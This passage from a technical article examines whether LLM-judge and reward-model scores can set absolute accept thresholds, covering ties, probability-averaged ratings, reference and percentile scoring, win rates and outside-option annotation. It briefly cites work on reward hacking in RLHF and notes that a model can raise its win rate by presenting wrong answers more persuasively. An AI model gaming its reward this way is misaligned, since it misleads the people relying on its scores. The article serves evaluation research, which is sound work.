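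Each prompt also had a fifth response, from a model told to be unhelpful. GPT-5 rated the ordinary responses above these in 98% of the pairs it didn't tie, compared with 68% when both responses were ordinary. Including the bad responses raised the overall correlation to 0.82 and the captured gain to 67%. These figures are misleading for best-of-N, where the hard part is choosing among similar drafts. They are more relevant to accepting and rejecting, provided that the bad outputs in deployment are as obvious as these were, and not subtle errors in otherwise good answers.

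Landesberg also ran five judges released in 2024 and 2025 on a sample of 500 prompts. For all five, the overall correlation exceeded the correlation within prompts, and the captured gain ranged from 19% for Llama 3.3 70B to 69% for GPT-5.2. Passing each judge's ratings through an increasing function fitted to the reference scores improved the overall correlation by 23% on average but didn't improve the captured gain. Such a function can make a judge's ratings more accurate without making the judge better at ranking.

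### Why judges give so many equal ratings

An instruction such as "rate this answer from 1 to 5" suggests an absolute scale, but judges use only a small part of it. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski asked three open language models to rate the HelpSteer2 responses this way. The most probable rating was 5 for 55% of the responses with Qwen3-8B, 69% with Llama 3.1 70B and 77% with Llama 3.1 8B. With whole-number ratings, the strictest possible threshold accepts only a 5, which is still more than half of the responses, so a developer cannot set a threshold that accepts only the best fifth.

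Finer scales don't necessarily reduce ties. In Landesberg's study, GPT-5 produced many ties on a scale from 0 to 100, while the reference scores tied for only 16% of the pairs. When Landesberg rounded the ratings to 20 levels, almost nothing changed, because GPT-5 had used only about 20 values.

The judge could often tell the tied responses apart. In 3,662 pairs, GPT-5's ratings were equal but the reference scores were not. When Landesberg showed it both responses and asked which was better, it chose one in 98% of these pairs, and its choices were right 78.5% of the time. This explains most of the rise in captured gain when comparisons replaced ratings for pairs. For four responses, the evidence is mixed. An analysis of incomplete comparison data gave a captured gain of 51%, but comparisons did worse than ratings in a stricter test that compared every pair and accounted for the number of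 tokens used.

Part of the missing information is in the probabilities that a language model computes before it writes a number. Suppose a judge gives one response a 60% chance of a 5 and a 40% chance of a 4, and gives another a 95% chance of a 5 and a 5% chance of a 4. If it writes the most probable number, both get a 5. The averages over the possible ratings are 4.6 and 4.95, which puts the second response ahead. Kwok and colleagues, in July 2026, built their verifier on this average:

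R = Σ p(v) × v

The sum runs over the possible ratings v, and p(v) is the probability of each. R is also averaged over several evaluations and over separate criteria, such as whether the output has the right format and whether the logs show errors.

This removed all ties on their benchmark of command-line tasks. A single evaluation with the averaged rating ordered 74.7% of pairs correctly, about as many as the mean of sixteen whole-number ratings. Repeating the averaged rating sixteen times raised this to 77.5%.

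Kwok and colleagues give an example of what happens to the ties. An AI agent had to speed up a database query without changing its output. In one attempt, the agent checked its result against the original query on the real database and was correct, while in the other it checked on a modified copy and was wrong. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated the two attempts 100 times.

| Rating method | Correct attempt higher | Tie | Wrong attempt higher |
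|---|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers, 1 to 5 | 12 | 88 | 0 |
| Average over ratings, 1 to 5 | 69 | 0 | 31 |
| Average over ratings, 1 to 20 | 77 | 0 | 23 |

This is an improvement for picking an attempt. Breaking the 88 ties at random would give the right answer about 56 times in 100, compared with 77 for the finest average. But the judge had identified the flawed check and classed it as a minor weakness, and in many of the ties both attempts got the same high rating, such as 5 out of 5. The wrong attempt would have passed an accept threshold, and an average of, say, 4.8 instead of 5 would prevent this only if the developer knew that 4.8 was too low.

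Averaging ratings makes them finer but doesn't give them a zero point. The scale may include descriptions of 4 and 5, but not of 4.8. For Llama 3.1 70B, half of the averaged ratings in Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's test were above 4.89, so a threshold that accepts less than half of the responses has to be between 4.89 and 5. Only labelled examples can show where in that range responses stop being acceptable.

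Averaging doesn't remove prompt offsets either. Kwok and colleagues point out that repeating an evaluation reduces random variation but leaves the bias unchanged. If a judge scores long, technical answers too high, the mean of sixteen evaluations will also be too high. On HelpSteer2, differences between prompts accounted for 32 to 50% of the variance in the three open judges' averaged ratings, but almost none of the variance in the human ratings.

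Some evidence suggests that averaging also brings ratings closer to human ones. When Kwok and colleagues averaged eight evaluations per video from a model that rates recordings of robots, the average distance from the human annotations fell from 1.11 to 0.72 points. This result concerns absolute values, but the model's developers had trained it for this task, and the study did not test an accept threshold.

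Some companies don't give users access to the probabilities. One workaround is to sample several ratings and average them. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski averaged ten ratings per response from Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, but 36% and 27% of pairs of responses to the same prompt still tied, respectively. Kwok and colleagues instead passed GPT-5.5's written analysis to Gemini 2.5 Flash and read the probabilities from Gemini. This ordered 80.1% of pairs correctly, compared with 74.9% for GPT-5.5's own whole-number ratings, and left no ties. These scores are on Gemini's scale, so a threshold chosen for GPT-5.5's ratings would not apply to them.

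### What a rising average allows

Meta reached a more optimistic conclusion in 2023, when it developed its Llama 2 chat models. Its reward models had learned from comparisons, so Meta tested whether their scores also measured the quality of single responses. It asked three annotators to rate each response in a test set from 1 to 7 and plotted the average reward score at each level of quality. The average rose with the ratings for both helpfulness and safety. Meta described the reward models as well calibrated with human preferences and inferred that it could use the score of a single response as a measure of quality.

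The finding fits the later results. If the level of the scores were arbitrary, we would not expect the average to rise so consistently. But the average can rise this way whether single scores contain a little error or a lot. Suppose responses with a rating of 3 score 0.4 on average, responses with a rating of 5 score 0.6, and a developer accepts everything above 0.5. If the scores at each rating follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.05, the threshold accepts 2% of the 3s and rejects 2% of the 5s. With the same averages but a standard deviation of 0.2, both figures are 31%.

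A developer setting a threshold also needs to know the likely rating of a response with a given score, whereas the plot shows the average score of responses with a given rating. The likely rating depends on how common each rating is. In the second case above, if there are nine responses rated 3 for every one rated 5, then 80% of the accepted responses are 3s.

The spread in released reward models is large. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski fitted a straight line from each model's scores to the helpfulness ratings, which explained 14 to 40% of the variance in the ratings. Some of the remaining variance comes from disagreement among annotators, which no verifier could predict. Even with a relationship this loose, the average score rises smoothly with the rating when enough responses are averaged at each rating.

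The trend does support comparing averages. If two versions of a chat model answer the same thousand prompts, the prompt offsets cancel and most of the random error averages out. Meta used its reward scores this way to track successive versions of Llama 2. Even then, a reward model can be biased towards the language model trained on its scores. Meta noted this risk when it compared its models with ChatGPT, and also had GPT-4 judge the comparison. Llama 2's lead was smaller under GPT-4.

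During training, Meta treated any response with a safety score below 0.15 as potentially unsafe, whatever the prompt. On its labelled safety test set, 89% of responses below this cutoff were unsafe, but the cutoff caught only 55% of all unsafe responses. The false accept rate was therefore 45%, even though the reward model's average score rose with the safety ratings.

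## Measuring against a reference response or a reference model

Meta used the same safety cutoff of 0.15 for every prompt, so a score offset that varied by prompt would make the cutoff stricter on some prompts than others. A developer can cancel the offset by comparing each response's score with that of a reference on the same prompt, such as a stock answer or a sample of another model's responses. This sets a zero point without requiring anyone to label responses as acceptable or unacceptable. However, a score of zero then means only that the response is as good as the reference, which may be bad.

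### Subtracting a reference score

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, call a response good if people would prefer it to a chosen reference response to the same prompt. If the Bradley–Terry formula holds, the score gap gives the probability of this directly:

P(y is good) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref))

Here y_ref is the reference response, which can differ for each prompt. The argument assumes the definition of "good" and that the reward model's score gaps match people's actual preference probabilities, which requires a well-trained reward model as well as the right formula. The paper's theorem also includes a condition about reinforcement learning, because it is meant to find the best reward for training, which is the logarithm of this probability, but an accept threshold doesn't need that condition. To accept responses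 that are good with probability p or more, a developer accepts those that outscore the reference by at least ln(p / (1 − p)) points, which is 0 for 50% and 2.2 for 90%.

Applying σ to the raw score would not work because the result would change with the prompt offset. Wang and colleagues therefore call a fixed reference value for all prompts "fundamentally not meaningful". In their training experiments, a reference of zero for every prompt did worse than the untransformed reward, while a separate reference for each prompt did better.

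Suppose the references in the example are ordinary responses from the same language model, scoring 0.2 for prompt A and 3.5 for prompt B. A's correct answer then has a 73% chance of being good, and A's wrong answer has a 27% chance. B's two wrong answers get 62% and 40%. A threshold at 50% accepts A's correct answer and one of B's wrong ones, which is better than accepting both. If B's reference were instead a correct answer that scored 6.0, its wrong answers would get 12% and 5%, and the same threshold would reject them.

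The choice of reference therefore determines what the threshold means. For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used variations of "I can't answer that". Such a refusal is harmless whatever the prompt, so a response that is at least as harmless is harmless enough. This reference is close to an absolute zero point and requires only one extra score per prompt. A refusal is a poor standard for helpfulness, so Wang and colleagues instead sampled 64 responses per prompt from the language model they were about to train and used the 85th percentile of their scores. To avoid sampling for every new prompt, they trained two small predictors, one for the mean of these scores and one for their standard deviation. They assumed the scores were normally distributed, which puts the 85th percentile about one standard deviation above the predicted mean.

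The same method can combine several requirements. If people judge helpfulness and harmlessness independently for a given response, the probability that it is good on both is the product of the two probabilities. A response with 90% on each gets 81%, while one with 45% and 99% gets 45%. Adding the two centred scores would rate these responses equally, because the second response's high score on one property offsets its low score on the other.

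The premise that σ(r − r_ref) gives a preference probability fails at the top of the scale. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) averaged σ(r − r_ref) over several reference responses to each prompt, ten by default. They trained language models on such rewards and checked how often another AI, DeepSeek-V3, preferred the trained model's responses to the starting model's. The computed preference tracked this win rate up to about 0.8 but was a poor guide above that. These responses came from models trained to score highly, which makes overrating more likely. A developer who sets a 90% threshold on such outputs can't assume that responses at the threshold would win 90% of the time.

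### The percentile among a model's responses

A percentile score compares a response with everything a reference model might have written for the same prompt. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, define it as the probability that the response outscores a random response from the reference model, with ties counting as half:

C(x, y) = P(r(x, y) > r(x, z)) + ½ P(r(x, y) = r(x, z)), with z drawn from the reference model

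The "calibrated reward" of a response y is its percentile score among responses from the reference model. It isn't a calibrated probability that y is correct or acceptable. The percentile is estimated by sampling K responses from the reference model, scoring them with the same reward model, and adding the share that y beats to half the share it ties with. If y beats 88 of 100 responses and ties with 4, its percentile score is 90%.

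Applying any increasing function to a prompt's scores leaves a response's percentile among the reference responses unchanged, so percentiles remove differences between prompts in the offset, scale and shape of their scores. But they also discard the size of the gaps. If a response scores 1.3 and three reference responses score 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, its estimated percentile is 100%, yet the Bradley–Terry formula gives it only a 55% chance, on average, of being preferred to one of them.

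Percentile scores for the reference model's own responses are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 if the raw scores are continuous, so that ties have probability zero. To see why, let F(s), the percentile of a score s, be the probability that a reference response scores s or less, and let s_u be the score at which F equals u. A reference response has a percentile of at most u exactly when it scores at most s_u, which has probability F(s_u) = u. This holds whatever the reward model learned. Even a reward model that returned random numbers would produce uniform percentiles, so uniformity is not evidence that the scores track quality.

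Raw scores do not work as percentiles. Balashankar and colleagues took ten prompts from a data set of conversations about helpfulness, scored 100 reference responses to each, and plotted the scores against their ranks. For most prompts, the points were well off the diagonal line that percentiles would have followed, by amounts that varied from prompt to prompt. A fixed threshold on the raw score would therefore be a different percentile for each prompt. They call this miscalibration, but pairwise training does not require scores to match ranks, and the plot does not show which responses were acceptable.

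With K samples, the standard error of an estimated percentile C is √(C(1 − C)/K). For K = 100 at the 90th percentile, this is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03, or 3 points, so a response whose true percentile is 90% will usually get an estimate between 84% and 96%. The paper also gives a more cautious bound that covers all possible responses to a prompt at once. For K = 100, it guarantees with 95% probability that no estimate is off by more than 13.6 points.

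Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, trained language models on percentile scores estimated from only 1 to 20 reference responses. With 20, the standard error at the 90th percentile is nearly 7 percentage points, and with one, the estimate can only be 0 or 100%. These errors matter less in training because they average out over many examples. A developer using a threshold judges each response separately, so they need more reference responses and must generate them for every new prompt. With K = 100 reference responses, checking one answer means generating and scoring 100 others.

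### The win rate against a fixed opponent

The average percentile score of a system's responses is its win rate against the reference model, as judged by the reward model. A win rate describes a whole system, so a developer can't use it to decide whether to accept a particular response. But a developer can set a win-rate threshold for releasing a new version of a model, for example by requiring the new version to beat the current one on at least 55% of prompts.

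In *From Scores to Signs*, Sood (2026) shows how to estimate a win rate with a cheap judge and a small set of trusted labels. For each prompt, the judge scores one response from each system, and z is the gap between the two scores. On the labelled prompts, the developer fits a function m(z), the probability that the first system really wins when the gap is z. The estimated win rate is the average of m(z) over the remaining prompts. The judge's scores don't have to mean anything in absolute terms, but the method assumes that a gap of a given size implies the same chance of winning on the remaining prompts as on the labelled ones.

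Sood tested how well the gaps predict wins on public data, with GPT-4.1-nano as the cheap judge and GPT-5 supplying the trusted labels. The cheap judge gave 61% of the 480 responses the same score, 0.85. When Sood paired the 480 responses regardless of prompt and left out ties, the judge agreed with GPT-5 about which was better in 73.6% of pairs. For pairs of responses to the same prompt, agreement was 84.6%, but only 26 pairs remained after leaving out 23 ties. In 18 of the 26, one response came from a model set up to be unhelpful, and the judge got all of these right. It got four of the other eight right, no better than guessing.

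Without trusted labels, a win rate computed from a judge's verdicts can be far off. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) used 414 human comparisons between Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Claude had won 49.6% of them. They estimated that GPT-4o-mini, as judge, recognised 81% of Claude's wins but only 50% of its losses. At those rates, it would award Claude about 65% of the comparisons (0.81 × 49.6% + 0.50 × 50.4%). Across 1,000 random splits of the data, none of the 90% confidence intervals computed from this judge's verdicts alone contained the true win rate.

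The simplest correction measures the judge's average error on the labelled comparisons and subtracts it from the judge's win rate. More efficient versions also weight the judge's verdicts by how informative they are. With human labels for 10% of the comparisons, these methods gave intervals that contained the true rate about as often as they should, but the intervals were 27 to 30 points wide, too wide to show whether a new version meets a 55% requirement. By the standard formula for a proportion, the 41 to 49 human labels alone would have given intervals of about 24 to 26 points, so judges this weak saved no labelling. However, *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (2025) reports that a similar correction did reduce the number of human labels needed, with judges ranging from a small reward model to GPT-4.

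### An all-wrong prompt and a nearly all-right one

Suppose a language model writes 100 responses to each of two prompts. All of its responses to prompt B are wrong. On the easy prompt C, 97 are right, and the reward model correctly ranks the three wrong ones at the bottom. A response to C at the 10th percentile is then right, but even a response to B at the 95th percentile is wrong. If the same model is also the reference, any percentile threshold accepts the same number of responses to each prompt.

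| Responses accepted per prompt | Wrong ones accepted (of 103) | Right ones accepted (of 97) | False accept rate | False reject rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| top 90 | 90 | 90 | 87% | 7% |
| top 50 | 50 | 50 | 49% | 48% |
| top 10 | 10 | 10 | 10% | 90% |

Half of the accepted responses are wrong at each of these thresholds. The AUC is 0.53, barely better than chance.

Converting scores to percentiles can lose information that a threshold needs, even when the verifier is perfect. Suppose a set of unit tests gives 1 to every correct program and 0 to every wrong one. If a tie counts as half a win, a failing program gets a percentile score of 50% on a prompt where all the reference programs fail, and a passing program gets the same score on a prompt where they all pass. Matrenok and colleagues count a tie as a full win, which would make both scores 100%. Under either rule, the percentile doesn't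 distinguish the failing program from the correct one. Matrenok and colleagues also derive a version of their training method for scores with only a few possible values, but it doesn't restore the lost information for a threshold.

Subtracting a reference score has the same problem if the reference is an ordinary response from the same model. On B the reference is wrong, and more persuasive wrong answers score above it. On C the reference is almost certainly right, but right answers with clumsier wording score below it. A correct reference written by an expert would help with B if the reward model scored it above the wrong answers. It could make C worse, because an adequate answer can still score below an expert's. The ideal reference for each prompt would be a barely acceptable response, but finding one requires somebody to judge what is acceptable.

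The win rate can improve on such prompts without any gain in correctness. Suppose half of an evaluation consists of prompts like B and half of prompts like C. A new version of the model is still wrong on every prompt like B, but it explains its wrong answers more clearly and wins 70% of those comparisons. On prompts like C it is right as often as before and wins 50%. Its overall win rate is 60%, though it gives as many wrong answers as the old version. If it instead declined to answer the prompts it could not solve, it might lose those comparisons, even though users would be safer.

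A high percentile is evidence that a response is better than the reference model's usual answer to that prompt, which is enough to pick the best draft or notice an unusually poor one. A positive centred score is evidence that a response is better than one particular reference, and a win rate above 50% is evidence that a system as a whole is better than its reference. None of these measures shows that an output is good enough. Sood considers win rates insufficient on their own for absolute guarantees or safety thresholds.

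The missing information is the share of the reference model's responses to each prompt that are acceptable. If that share is a, and the verifier ranks acceptable responses above unacceptable ones, the right threshold is the percentile 1 − a. This threshold is 3% for C and 100% for B, where no response from the reference model passes. The raw level of the scores contains some information about a. Subtracting the reference means removes that information, which explains why selection became worse when Modrzejewski and Radzikowski did so. Converting scores to percentiles also removes it.

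### Replacing the reference model

A percentile threshold also depends on which model supplies the reference responses, and on settings such as its system prompt. Suppose a developer replaces the reference model. The old model's scores on a prompt follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the new model's scores follow one with mean 1 and the same standard deviation. A response that scores 1.28 is at the 90th percentile of the old model but only the 61st of the new one. Keeping the threshold at the 90th percentile therefore raises the required score from 1.28 to 2.28, which only about 1% of the old model's responses would reach.

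If the developer keeps the old model as the reference, the threshold stays at 1.28 and accepts 39% of the new model's responses instead of 10%. This is more useful, since a better model should have more of its responses accepted. If the reference always changes with the deployed model, the threshold accepts 10% of responses after every update, even if an update makes the model much worse.

A frozen reference eventually becomes too weak to be informative. When Matrenok and colleagues trained on responses from a stronger model, most of those responses scored above nearly all the reference responses, and adding more references barely changed the results. If every output is above the 99th percentile, a percentile threshold can hardly separate them.

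An opponent that is too strong causes the same problem for win rates. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, had AI judges compare 22 language models on 750 prompts, using each model in turn as the fixed opponent. OpenAI's o3, the strongest model, beat every other model on about 500 of the prompts, so those prompts could not help rank the others. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the ranking by win rate against o3 had a correlation of 0.82 with the ranking from all possible pairings, compared with 0.96 for the ranking against the mid-ranked Gemma 3 27B. An opponent of middling strength is best for ranking models. For a release decision, the developer should also already know that the opponent is good enough.

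A developer who replaces the opponent has to run the comparisons again and choose a new threshold, because old win rates can't be reliably converted to the new opponent. If a system beats the old opponent 70% of the time and the new opponent beats the old one 60% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that the system will beat the new opponent 61% of the time, but this assumes that the judge's preferences are consistent. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that when GPT-4-Turbo compared three models in pairs, its preferences were contradictory on 4 to 8% of instructions. For example, it preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. For GPT-3.5-Turbo the figure was 21 to 23%. Averaged over all instructions, GPT-4-Turbo's preferences contained no such cycles among the 20 models tested, but the win rates were inconsistent enough that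 the ranking changed with the opponent.

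## Learning what is good enough from absolute judgements

Comparisons can't show what share of a model's responses to a prompt are acceptable, so someone has to judge whether individual responses are good enough. If the training data include such judgements, a reward model can learn the zero point as well as the ranking.

### Letting annotators reject everything

In October 2025, Rho and Lee proposed letting annotators reject all the responses in a comparison instead of picking the best one. Economists call this extra choice an outside option, like leaving a shop without buying anything.

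Let r(x, y) be the value of response y to prompt x, and let C(x) be the value of rejecting everything. The annotator perceives each value with some random noise and takes the option that looks best. Rho and Lee assume that the noise is independent for each option and follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. The difference between two such noise terms is logistic, so with two responses and no way to reject them, this is the Bradley–Terry model. With the outside option, the probability that the annotator picks response y_i is

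P(y_i) = e^(r(x, y_i)) / (e^(C(x)) + Σ_j e^(r(x, y_j)))

Now divide the top and bottom by e^(C(x)), and write R(x, y) for r(x, y) − C(x):

P(y_i) = e^(R(x, y_i)) / (1 + Σ_j e^(R(x, y_j)))

P(reject all) = 1 / (1 + Σ_j e^(R(x, y_j)))

Dividing the first probability by the second leaves e^(R(x, y_i)), so

R(x, y_i) = ln(P(y_i) / P(reject all))

The reward R of a response is the log-odds that annotators pick it over rejecting everything, and rejection has a reward of 0. Annotators who see a single response accept it with probability σ(R), which is 50% at R = 0 and 73% at R = 1.

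The 1 in the denominator fixes the level of the scores. A prompt offset now changes the predicted rejection rate, which can be checked against the data. In the running example, scores of 4.0 and 3.1 for prompt B imply that annotators reject both answers about 1% of the time. Suppose they actually reject both 80% of the time and pick the higher-scoring one in 71% of the remaining cases. The best-fitting scores are then about −1.7 and −2.6. The gap is still 0.9, but a threshold at zero now rejects both answers.

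The assumption of independent noise can fail when responses resemble each other, as drafts from one language model often do. Suppose annotators reject a response half the time when they see it alone, so its reward is 0. When they see it with a near-copy, the formula predicts that they reject both only a third of the time. But an annotator who dislikes one will usually dislike the other, so the actual rate stays near a half, and training on such pairs lowers both rewards to about −0.7. Rho and Lee acknowledge that correlated options would need a more complex noise model.

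### Rebalancing the data moves the zero

Annotators may seldom use the outside option, and developers who train classifiers often resample their data when one outcome is rare. Here, that would damage the zero point. Let Q(i) be the share of cases in which annotators picked response i, Q(0) the share in which they rejected everything, and H(i) and H(0) the shares after resampling. Rho and Lee take from econometrics the result that training then produces

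R′(x, y_i) = R(x, y_i) + ln(H(i) / Q(i)) − ln(H(0) / Q(0))

For example, suppose annotators see two responses at a time, pick each in 45% of cases and reject both in 10%. A developer resamples the data so that each outcome makes up a third. This shifts the scores by ln(0.333/0.45) − ln(0.333/0.10), or −1.5. A response that 73% of annotators would accept drops from 1.0 to −0.5, so a threshold at zero rejects it. If annotators instead reject both responses in 80% of cases, the same resampling adds 2.1, which would raise the better of B's two wrong answers from −1.7 to 0.4.

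Neither shift changes any ranking, so the developer wouldn't notice it in a test of pairwise accuracy. But each shift is the same for all responses, so a developer who has recorded both sets of shares can subtract it. Rho and Lee advise against rebalancing at all. They would treat a high rejection rate as a sign that the language model itself needs more training.

### A threshold that rises with the number of drafts

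Rho and Lee tested their method in a small experiment with simulated annotators. Gemma 3, a 270-million-parameter language model, continued the openings of film reviews. A continuation counted as acceptable if a sentiment classifier gave it a probability above 50% of being positive. To simulate an annotator's choice, a program rescaled this probability to run from −1 to 1, added Gumbel noise to the scores of two continuations and to a zero for rejection, and recorded which of the three scored highest. The noise was large enough that even a continuation with a perfect score of 1 would lose to rejection 27% of the time. The reward model learned from 10,000 of these choices.

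When the system accepted the highest-scoring draft if its reward was above 0, false accepts rose from 104 with one draft to 210 with 32. Learning the zero point had not solved the problem, because the highest of many noisy scores is more likely to be above 0 than a single score is. Rho and Lee therefore raise the threshold as the number of drafts, N, increases.

Let F(s) be the probability that a single draft scores s or less. The highest of N independent drafts scores s or less only if all of them do, which has probability F(s)^N. Rho and Lee require the highest of N drafts to stay below the threshold τ_N as often as a single draft stays below zero:

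F(τ_N)^N = F(0), so F(τ_N) = F(0)^(1/N)

Suppose one draft in 150 scores above zero on prompts where almost every draft is bad. With 32 drafts and a threshold of zero, the system would accept a draft on 19% of these prompts. The rule lowers this to one prompt in 150 by raising the threshold until only about one draft in 4,800 exceeds it. In the experiment, the threshold τ_N was 0.26 for 4 drafts, 0.60 for 16 and 0.75 for 32.

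The system first wrote 16 drafts and stopped if the best one passed the threshold for 16. Otherwise it wrote 16 more and applied the threshold for 32. Having two chances to pass makes the system about one and a half times as likely as intended to accept a draft on such prompts.

| Method | Bad accepted | Bad rejected | Good accepted | Good rejected | False accept rate | False reject rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
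| Best of 32, threshold 0 | 210 | 177 | 1,539 | 74 | 54% | 5% |
| Up to 32 drafts, rising threshold | 63 | 336 | 1,053 | 548 | 16% | 34% |

(The counts in each row add up to 2,000, although the paper gives the number of test prompts as 1,000.)

Rho and Lee emphasise the 70% drop in false accepts, from 210 to 63, but the system also rejected over seven times as many good responses as before. Any stricter threshold reduces false accepts at the expense of more false rejects, and the experiment doesn't compare the rule with a fixed threshold such as 0.5. It therefore shows that a stricter threshold worked, but not that this rule chooses a better one than trial and error would.

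The estimate of F is also a weak point. Rho and Lee took it from prompts on which the reward model itself scored almost no drafts above zero (at most one in 150, with their settings). If the reward model overrates every answer to a prompt, as it does with prompt B in the original example, that prompt doesn't count as hard and doesn't affect the threshold. Thresholds this high also depend on very few scores. Even if all 500 candidate prompts had been hard, with 150 drafts each, only about 16 of the 75,000 scores would have been above a threshold that one draft in 4,800 exceeds.

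### Grades from users' reactions

Users give some absolute judgements for free, so not all of them have to come from paid annotators. In February 2026, Peng and colleagues trained WildReward on users' reactions in WildChat, a large public collection of chatbot conversations. Such feedback is scarce and mostly negative. In a sample of 10,000 conversations, 82% of the follow-up messages expressed no opinion, 17% were critical and 1% were positive.

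The grades are explicit rejection (1), correcting an error (2), positive engagement (3) and explicit satisfaction (4). The training method, ordinal regression, treats a grade of 3 as a yes to "above 1" and "above 2" and a no to "above 3". If the reward model's probabilities of a yes are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, the loss is −ln 0.9 − ln 0.6 − ln 0.8, or 0.84. Training uses only the order of the grades and doesn't assume that the steps between them are equal. Like the pointwise loss in search ranking, this loss fixes the absolute level of the scores.

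Peng and colleagues use these probabilities to compute an expected grade, which does treat the steps as equal. The predictions above give 1 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 2.7, and so do predictions of 1.0, 0.4 and 0.3. But the chance of a positive reaction (a grade above 2) is 60% in the first case and 40% in the second. A developer who wants to accept responses that users will probably like should put the threshold on this probability instead of the expected grade.

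Peng and colleagues also tested whether scores can be compared across prompts. They sorted the reactions to 5,000 held-out responses into positive and negative, dropped some of the negative ones to balance the groups, and checked about 1,000 cases by hand, removing complaints that seemed to reflect personal taste. This left 948 responses from different conversations. WildReward had a significantly higher AUC on them than the comparison-trained reward models in the test. Some of this advantage probably arose because the same procedure produced the labels for both WildReward's training data and the test. AUC also doesn't show whether predictions made with 60% probability are right 60% of the time.

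That last question matters because Peng and colleagues dropped the neutral reactions from the training data. WildReward therefore estimates how likely a user who expresses a clear opinion is to be pleased. By the paper's figures, positive cases make up roughly 30% of the training data, compared with about 6% of the clear opinions in the initial sample. The share is higher mainly because the final procedure counts interested follow-up questions as positive. Changing what counts as positive would move the zero point, as rebalancing does in the outside-option model.

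Users' standards can also differ from a developer's. Some users had complained when a chatbot correctly refused a harmful request, and Peng and colleagues corrected 572 labels that came from such complaints, about 0.3% of the data. Without the corrections, the smaller version of WildReward preferred a justified refusal to a harmful answer in 29% of test pairs, down from 90%, and preferred a helpful answer to an unnecessary refusal in 97%, up from 72%.

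### Combining a ranking loss with an absolute one

A developer may want to train on comparisons and absolute labels together, but adding the two losses can pull the scores in different directions. Bai and colleagues explain why with two losses from search ranking. Suppose users click on one document with probability 0.9 and on another with probability 0.5. The pointwise logistic loss is smallest when each score equals the log-odds of a click, which gives 2.2 and 0. The softmax loss is smallest when the shares e^(s_i) / Σ_j e^(s_j) match the documents' shares of the total click probability, 0.9/1.4 and 0.5/1.4. This requires a gap of ln(0.9/0.5), or 0.6, between the scores. Adding a constant to both scores can't resolve the conflict, because it leaves the gap unchanged.

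Bai and colleagues replace e^(s) in the softmax loss with σ(s), so the shares become σ(s_i) / Σ_j σ(s_j). Scores of 2.2 and 0 now give exactly 0.9/1.4 and 0.5/1.4, so the ranking loss and the pointwise loss are smallest at the same scores. The new ranking loss must still be combined with the pointwise one, because probabilities of 0.45 and 0.25 would produce the same shares. When used alone on the public search data set described earlier, it had a log loss of 1.17, about twice that of the pointwise loss. Google uses the combined version in YouTube's search, and Bai and colleagues report that it improved both the ranking and the click predictions there.

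The Bradley–Terry loss doesn't have this conflict if every pair contains one acceptable and one unacceptable response. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that the two responses are acceptable. If the labels are independent and exactly one response is acceptable, the odds that it is the first are p₁(1 − p₂) to p₂(1 − p₁). The logarithm of these odds is the difference between the responses' log-odds of being acceptable, which is also the gap between their scores when the pointwise loss is minimized.

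With ordinary preferences, one score can't always represent both which answer annotators prefer and which answers they would accept. Suppose 95% of annotators would accept either of two answers, but 88% prefer the one with clearer formatting. Fitting the comparisons requires a gap of 2 points between the scores, while fitting the acceptance labels requires no gap. The outside-option model has the same problem because it uses one number for both picking and rejecting. If its reward for the better-formatted answer matches the 95% acceptance rate, the other answer's reward must be 2 points lower, which implies that only 72% of annotators would accept it. Separate outputs for preference and acceptability may be safer where annotators often prefer one acceptable response to another for its style.

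### Ratings and comparisons of the same responses

The choice between ratings and comparisons is hard to study because most data sets contain only one of them. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) collected both for the same responses. Annotators saw a prompt with two responses, rated each for helpfulness and other qualities on a five-point scale, and then said which was better and by how much, without the option of a tie.

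Reward models trained on ratings and those trained on comparisons were about equally good at choosing between responses. On RewardBench, which tests such choices, a model trained to predict helpfulness ratings scored 93.0%. Models trained on comparisons scored 91.5% with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss and 92.7% with a version that gives more weight to strong preferences. Training on ratings and then on comparisons gave 93.7%, and amplifying the changes from the second stage raised this to 94.1%.

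RewardBench can't show which of these models is suitable for a threshold, because every item is a choice between two responses to one prompt. Their score ranges are more informative. The model trained on ratings usually stayed between 0 and 4, where 3 means "mostly helpful". The most accurate model started out as that model, but its scores ran from −33.5 to 2.7. Its second stage of training used only comparisons, so nothing kept the scores on the rating scale. A developer who needs an absolute score therefore has to keep some absolute labels in the loss until training ends. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues recommend ratings for filtering data by a fixed threshold, and comparisons for reinforcement learning.

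Their annotators could also choose "Neither response is valid". One example in the guidelines asks for the time in Singapore when it is 1 pm in San Francisco, and both responses are wrong. This choice is close to an outside option, but the researchers discarded these votes because they don't help to rank the two responses. As Rho and Lee note, a reward model needs these votes to learn acceptability. In their resampling formula, discarding them sets H(0) to 0, which makes the shift infinite. Training an outside-option model on the remaining data could always reduce the loss by raising every score.

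But keeping the votes would not have been enough to find the right deployment threshold. Under the guidelines, annotators were to use the option only for egregious failures and to state a preference whenever both responses avoided a critical error, so the zero point would have separated terrible responses from poor ones.

### Are ratings too inconsistent?

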